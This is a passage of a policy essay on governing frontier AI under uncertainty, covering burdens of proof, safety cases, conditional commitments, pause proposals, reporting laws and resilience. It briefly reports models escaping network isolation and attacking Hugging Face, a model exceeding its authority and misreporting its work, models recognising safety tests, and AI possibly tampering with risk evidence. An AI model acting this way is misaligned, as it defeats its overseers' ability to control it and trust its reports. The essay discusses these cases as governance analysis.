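Casper and colleagues' reply is better where it distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce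 the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, such as registering the most advanced models with the government, letting outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

In the deployment example, each extra tenth of dangerous systems that a test catches is worth 5. If a reporting rule raised that share, s, from 0.3 to 0.4 and its downsides came to less than 5, it would be worth adopting even while people disagreed about how dangerous AI is likely to be. But the reports have value here only if someone can use them to change a decision.

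Casper and colleagues slightly understate the downsides of registration and reporting. They argue that registration imposes a negligible burden because at worst it creates some unnecessary paperwork. But rivals and thieves can also learn from reports where to look, and companies may write them less candidly than readers hope. Casper and colleagues themselves quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a fault can lose them a lawsuit. A duty to report dangers gives a company another reason not to look for them, unless the law also specifies what it must look for. They answer the objection that reporting leads to stricter rules by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

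The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani's group asks for strong evidence only before highly committal policies and, like Casper and colleagues, wants incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. Casper and colleagues object that the group gives regulators no specific role in these measures and sets goals so vague that existing work might already meet some of them.

The two sides still disagree about costly restrictions aimed at dangers that can't be demonstrated without the disaster itself. How much evidence it makes sense to require depends on the stakes. If a test catches 60% of dangerous systems, waiting for its result is better than deploying immediately once the chance that the system is dangerous passes about 1.7%. A regulator who used the civil court standard of "more likely than not" would let developers skip the test until that chance reached 50%, which is much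 too high for deployment. A regulator can reasonably require good evidence that the chance is above 2%, but requiring proof that the disaster will happen would ignore the stakes.

### What a pause would teach

People who call for a pause in AI development usually claim that researchers would learn something from the extra time. They should therefore be able to say what researchers would learn and how anyone would know that the pause can end.

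In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions define when the prohibition would end, but the statement doesn't specify which research would bring about the consensus or how many dissenters it could have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate, months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the skeptics and the concerned, so agreement would have to come from new results. No experiment could meet the condition of public support, which concerns who has the right to take such a gamble.

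Amodei's September 2026 essay argues that extra time would teach researchers more now than it would have in 2023. He thought the pause proposed that year made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. He now thinks current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

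He hopes to repair dangerous systems as well as catch them, which is slightly more valuable because a repaired system earns 100 instead of nothing. If a year's delay reduces the payoff by 10 and lets researchers repair a share r of the systems that would have been dangerous, waiting is worth 35 + 55r. A one-year delay is worthwhile if r is above 18%, and a two-year delay is worthwhile if it is above 36%. Those targets don't sound extremely difficult, but no one has a track record of forecasting alignment progress that would show whether researchers can reach them.

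The comparison with bacteria also weakens Amodei's argument. If the models of 2023 were too primitive for learning about those of 2026, today's may be too primitive for learning about a superintelligence, and a skeptic could repeat his argument at every stage. Amodei partly avoids this problem by asking for slower progress instead of a halt. Developers would keep building new models, and researchers would have longer to study each one before the next. But each new model would bring some new danger as well as evidence.

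Other lab heads agreed with him within hours. Sam Altman accepted his proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Elon Musk wrote that he was right. Demis Hassabis thought the direction was right but said that the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In July, Hassabis had proposed a body that would test the most advanced models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and that investors would be paying partly for its reputation for safety. That is a fair reason to check what the companies do with the time, which is one purpose of having evaluators inside them.

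Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws to slow development instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that these could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything. Amodei would also make companies meet safety thresholds before going further, which ties the delay to results, though the value of a threshold depends on the quality of the test used to check it.

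In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that a year or two is far too short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, believe that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, they would want development to resume, as slowly as possible without losing. The pause could therefore end because of what governments learn about each other, even if researchers have learned nothing more about alignment.

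How long a pause can be worthwhile depends on how much value is lost with each year of delay. If each year loses 10, a tenth of everything safe AI would be worth, a pause has to be shorter than five and a half years to beat deploying now, even if it ends with every dangerous system repaired. Someone who counts benefits over centuries will think a year's delay loses far less than that, and could accept a pause of decades. A person with a fatal illness may lose everything in a single year. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how fast alignment research can go, but people who agreed on that could still want pauses of very different lengths.

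Governments could also prepare for a slowdown without starting one. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking their government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support early preparation of this kind, choosing steps that the country would hardly regret if the danger proves exaggerated. Such tools have option value. If there is a one in ten chance that they will be needed, they are worth building if using them in that case would save more than ten times their cost. But a government could also use them for bad reasons, such as protecting a favored company, and any estimate of their value should include that risk.

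Governments would have to be willing to use these tools. President Trump dismissed Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But by the end of November, the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would let each side learn from the other's accidents, though it would not slow AI development.

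Some people want to stop AI development whatever future evidence shows. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. No test result would end that ban, so the value of keeping options open can't justify it. Its supporters have to argue either that nobody could ever make such a system safe enough, or that people shouldn't build one even if it were safe.

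## Who must prove what, and rules that can change

Most proposals for governing AI, apart from permanent bans, base what a developer may do on evidence about its systems. That evidence is often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who had to prove what.

### Burden and standard of proof

The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is too weak. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the defendant is acquitted if it is unclear whether they committed the crime. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show regulators that it is safe and that it works, so the medicine stays off the market if its safety or effectiveness is unknown.

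Suppose everyone agrees that a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the government has to show with 95% confidence that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the model is safe, the developer can't release it, because the chance that it is safe is only 90%. The two rules give opposite results for any chance of danger between 5% and 95%. With a standard of "more likely than not", they would give the same result unless the chance of danger was exactly 50%.

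The burden of proof also matters more when tests are poor. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 5 are dangerous. Tests clear 57 of the safe models and expose 3 of the dangerous ones, but leave 38 safe and 2 dangerous ones in doubt. Society loses the use of those 38 safe models if developers carry the burden, while the 2 dangerous ones are released if the government carries it. Putting the burden on developers is the better choice if the harm from one dangerous release is more than 19 times the benefit of one safe release. If tests left only four models in doubt, far less would depend on who carries the burden.

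Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) want the state to justify any limit it places on freedom. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they contrast requiring a license to develop certain models, which restricts people, with publicly funding defenses against AI risks, which doesn't. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was overstepping its authority. But releasing a model can also impose harm on people who never agreed to it, such as the victims of an attack that the model made possible. The developer's belief that the model is safe may be as controversial as the regulator's belief that it isn't, so a rule against imposing controversial beliefs on others doesn't clearly favor either.

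A company can shift its internal burden of proof by changing what it assumes. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company had begun planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Under such an assumption, staff need evidence to relax safeguards rather than to tighten them.

### Approval with a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It might start from the claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, divide that into smaller claims about the network and the software, and give evidence for each. A reviewer can challenge any part of the argument. If the reviewer rejects the case, the developer can't take the next step.

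The best argument for this approach is that the people who know the system best and profit from it have to find out whether it is safe. Regulators also don't have to guess in advance which tests will matter. Anthropic gives a similar reason for recommending that developers of the most advanced models make a "strong argument" for safety. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company can't yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had passed a danger threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

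The main objection is that nobody knows how to write a good safety case for advanced AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model brings new and complex behavior. Anthropic adds that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so the people writing it will have to consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

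OpenAI now uses a form of approval internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The people who want to advance it therefore carry the burden of proof, but they only have to convince colleagues. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, "may" review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

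OpenAI's rules on doubt are strict for small decisions. When monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also put its tightest controls on its Astra models because they *might* have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. After a research model got past the network isolation on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post.

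OpenAI's decisions about releases are harder to interpret. In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model clearly failed the company's own tests, mainly by exceeding its authority and reporting its work badly to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Yet it had released the earlier Astra model even though outside testers couldn't judge it. One would expect these decisions if doubters still bore the burden of proof at the release stage.

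### Commitments triggered by tests

In a conditional commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability, such as significantly helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have that ability. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the same approach that year, including readiness to pause if the safeguards weren't in place.

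People who disagree about the odds can agree on a promise like this without first persuading each other. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away should expect the promise to impose little burden, and someone who expects the ability next year gets the safeguards in time.

In practice, the tests have not given a clear yes or no. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

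When test results are unclear, whether safeguards apply depends on how the rule is worded. They don't apply if the rule requires tests to show that a model is dangerous, but they do if it requires them unless tests show that the model is well short of danger. Anthropic moved to the second version in October 2024 and has applied the relevant safeguards in unclear cases since. This worked because the safeguards were not too burdensome. But it did little to persuade other companies and governments to act, since uncertainty is a weak argument for asking them to.

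A pause would be far more expensive than a filter on questions about viruses. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If the careful developers stopped, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

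The new policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also delay if it can't yet match the precautions of the relevant competitors and has strong evidence that all of them can make such arguments.

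Neither promise applies without good evidence of how far behind the competitors are and how careful they are, and those companies guard their secrets. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. So although doubt about a model's safety may call for caution, the company is not bound by its promise to delay when it is unsure about its competitors.

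Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether to go ahead, based on a risk report that the company writes about its own models. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report too. For a highly capable model, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version of the report if the public version omits important information. The reviewers can't block the decision, but Anthropic asks them to publish their opinion within 30 days.

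In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company. In a companion post, he argues that people made decisions relying on the old promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements between laboratories harder. Stopping alone could be useless or even harmful if competitors continue, so promising to stop regardless was probably a mistake. But Anthropic could have included the condition about competitors in 2023, when it would have looked prudent, and adding it as the hard cases came closer makes the company's next promise less believable.

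Rules for a fast-moving technology have to change. Anthropic's policy page lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all issued by May 26, three months after version 3.0. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company made such changes because it learned something or because it was backing away from its commitments. The February text requires board approval for any change and publication no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until that day. Giving a month's notice, along with the evidence that prompted the change, would be a small burden and would let critics object beforehand.

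Anthropic can still choose to pause after dropping its duty to do so. On November 30, it announced that it had pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that the delay could grow if it wasn't satisfied by January (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which a company can do while it continues training. The share price rose by about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is only slight evidence against the view that investors always punish caution.

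### Rules that buy knowledge

Reporting rules require a developer to share what it knows or let others investigate for themselves, but not to prove that a model is safe. Casper and colleagues argue that these rules produce the evidence every other policy needs. This argument holds for both optimists and pessimists. The main objection is that information protects nobody unless someone is required to act on it.

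California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to TensorFeed. Each developer chooses its own method and decides what to do if the results for a model are unclear.

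The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company means to comply with both laws, describes how it assesses and mitigates risks from the models it has released. It also covers the risk that some models used only inside the company might get around human oversight. A systemic risk means a foreseeable incident that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage (Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*). That financial threshold is a hundredth of the $100 billion that LEAP used in its question about a major AI-driven disaster, so a company can't avoid the duty by arguing that extinction is unlikely.

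Neither set of duties requires a developer to wait for permission. But in August 2026 European regulators gained enforcement powers under Article 93 of the Act, which some LEAP panelists had named as the earliest plausible way for a government to restrict a release. If a result is unclear in Europe, the developer can therefore go ahead unless the regulator decides to step in.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". That is slightly unfair, because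 the outside auditors are new. But if an auditor can't tell whether the controls work, the company only has to report this to its own board.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is wider. Developers that signed it promised to tell the public about known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, and build in ways to shut those systems down. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they also agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The Call also appears to have no rule for a model that the experts can't judge.

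It also commits governments to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That could eventually give the information practical consequences. If a court could hold a developer responsible for releasing a model after its own evaluators had reported an unclear result, that result would matter even though no official had blocked the release. But liability works badly for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

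### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for shocks than try to work out which model will cause them. They take the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Marchant and Stevens compare it with risk analysis and precaution, which try to deal with risks before a technology spreads, and with liability, which comes afterward. A resilience policy also starts before the harm, but it aims to limit the damage when harm occurs.

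*AI as Normal Technology* proposes several measures that don't require anyone to show first that a particular model is dangerous. They include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for software developers who want to use AI to defend their products. To prevent bioterrorism, Narayanan and Kapoor favor restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether the terrorist got instructions from a chatbot or a website.

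Resilience is the only one of the four approaches that accounts for outcomes nobody has listed. *AI as Normal Technology* calls most of the measures "no regret" policies, meaning they help however AI turns out. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later clarification by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that resilience is also meant for more diffuse harms, where officials have to react quickly to effects they couldn't foresee.

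They admit that a few of their proposals could go badly wrong. Releasing models openly and promoting competition would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling everything, but it might also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They doubt that a compromise between the two aims would work. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps less with open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Resilience also depends on enough of society surviving the shock to recover from it.

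They reply that concentrating control creates dangers of its own. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly affect every service built on it. A policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands can also fail all at once if someone steals the weights.

Whether defenders can keep up is partly a factual question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automatic searches for software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. Many LEAP panelists are more pessimistic. In the survey reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the FBI to record $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI gives attackers the advantage. These forecasts could be wrong,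 and fraud losses could rise even while software gets safer, but the forecasts suggest that resilience will need a lot of money and attention to work.

### One model with inconclusive tests

Suppose a developer has trained a model that beats its predecessor at nearly everything. It scores well on quick tests of biological knowledge, so nobody can rule out that it would help someone make a weapon. A proper laboratory trial of that risk would take many months. The model behaves well in safety tests but often identifies them as tests. Outside evaluators say they can't tell whether it is safe.

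| Arrangement | Who has to show what, and to whom | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an outside regulator | The developer shows the regulator that the model is safe | The developer can't release it |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Staff show colleagues that the safeguards are sufficient | The reviewers decide, and leaders can overrule their advisers |
| Anthropic's February 2026 policy | The company justifies its decision in its own risk report | Existing safeguards apply, but no promise to delay unless it knows enough about its rivals |
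| California's SB 53 | The developer shows the public how it assesses risk | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act | The developer assesses and reduces systemic risks, under regulators' supervision | The developer can release it, and regulators can intervene |
| Paris Call | Developers tell the public about known risks and admit outside experts | No fixed consequence |
| Resilience | Nobody has to show anything about this model | The developer releases it, and society strengthens its defenses |

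Only outside approval reliably stops the model. It would also stop most harmless models with the same test results, perhaps 38 out of every 40 in the earlier example. A regulator could reduce that loss by requiring less proof for steps that are easier to reverse. Letting a hundred vetted organizations use a model through the company's servers might require only a plausible case that nothing terrible will follow, while publishing its weights would require a very strong case. The limited release would also produce evidence about real use.

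A limited release is a good answer to the worry about weapons, because the company knows its customers and can cut them off. It helps much less with the worry that the model will escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, because the important decision then comes before any release.

The laboratory trial takes months, so a rule must either hold back every model until its results arrive or allow its release without them. Results that arrive after release can still justify tighter safeguards on newer models. If last year's model gave novices real help with a weapon, this year's stronger one probably does too, unless its developer has removed the ability. Late results can rarely justify relaxing safeguards, because a newer model may help where the older one couldn't.

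### Thresholds, tests and small firms

Critics object that thresholds still depend on the outcome forecasts that everyone distrusts. To decide that "significant help to a novice" is the dangerous level, someone has to predict what novices, suppliers and police will do. SB 53 avoids this by setting its threshold at 10^26 calculations, which an auditor can count, but the amount of computation is only loosely related to danger.

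The objection is right that every threshold relies on a forecast, but that forecast is much weaker than a probability of doom. It requires a judgment that models above the line deserve more care than those below it, without a date or a percentage. Incidents can serve as triggers too. OpenAI's 11-day stop in September followed a containment failure that people could recognize without predicting anything. Such triggers don't help when the first sign of a danger is the disaster itself.

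The complaint that companies write their own tests is harder to answer. The White House accord requires an outside auditor but sets no common testing method, and the companies will meet to agree on standards themselves (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, though it excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so the companies have influenced the legal rules as well as the voluntary ones.

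Defenders can answer that the companies have the expertise, and that OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's own tests can stop a product. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop it. Stronger evidence would be a company withholding a model that customers badly want because it failed a safety test they don't care about.

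Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Shared tests would prevent each company from picking the easiest one, but three of the largest developers would still be writing the tests. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough. Amodei, its chief executive, now wants a law that requires risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and he writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Outsiders with employee-level access could at least see which tests a company ran and chose not to mention.

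Strict approval rules can also protect big companies from competition. A $20 million safety case would cost 4% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with fewer developers, more services would rely on the same models, and only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

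Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small firms, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue threshold. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers and suggests that one analysis could cover a whole group of models. Exempting small firms works as long as only rich companies can build dangerous systems. As training gets cheaper, small exempt firms will be able to build systems that only the largest companies can build today, and lawmakers will have to either place the burden on these firms or leave their models unexamined.

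### Will a government block a release?

LEAP's organizers asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. They also thought governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

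The survey closed on June 10. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company blocked access for everyone (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said its review had found only a few relatively minor software vulnerabilities, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

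The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious use. The burden of proof was therefore on the developer for eighteen days, under an export-control law that the government had mostly used for chips and other hardware. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the episode, because the models were already on the market when the order came.

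OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. In late June the company released it only to vetted partners. The Indian Express reports that this followed discussions with the government, while The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* refers to government "requests" and *US Govt Lifts Export Controls* to a directive. If the government ordered it, this looks very much like a restriction on an initial release, and it came within weeks of a survey that put the chance of such a restriction by 2028 at only 25%. If the government only requested it, OpenAI limited the release voluntarily. The organizers would also have to decide whether national security counts as safety. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would look into the case.

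The most visible restraint since then has come from companies. OpenAI has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. This fits the view of the panelists who expected a restriction to come late. President Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", CBS News reports. But his administration cut off two of the most advanced models within days of their launch, and it could probably use the same legal power before a launch.
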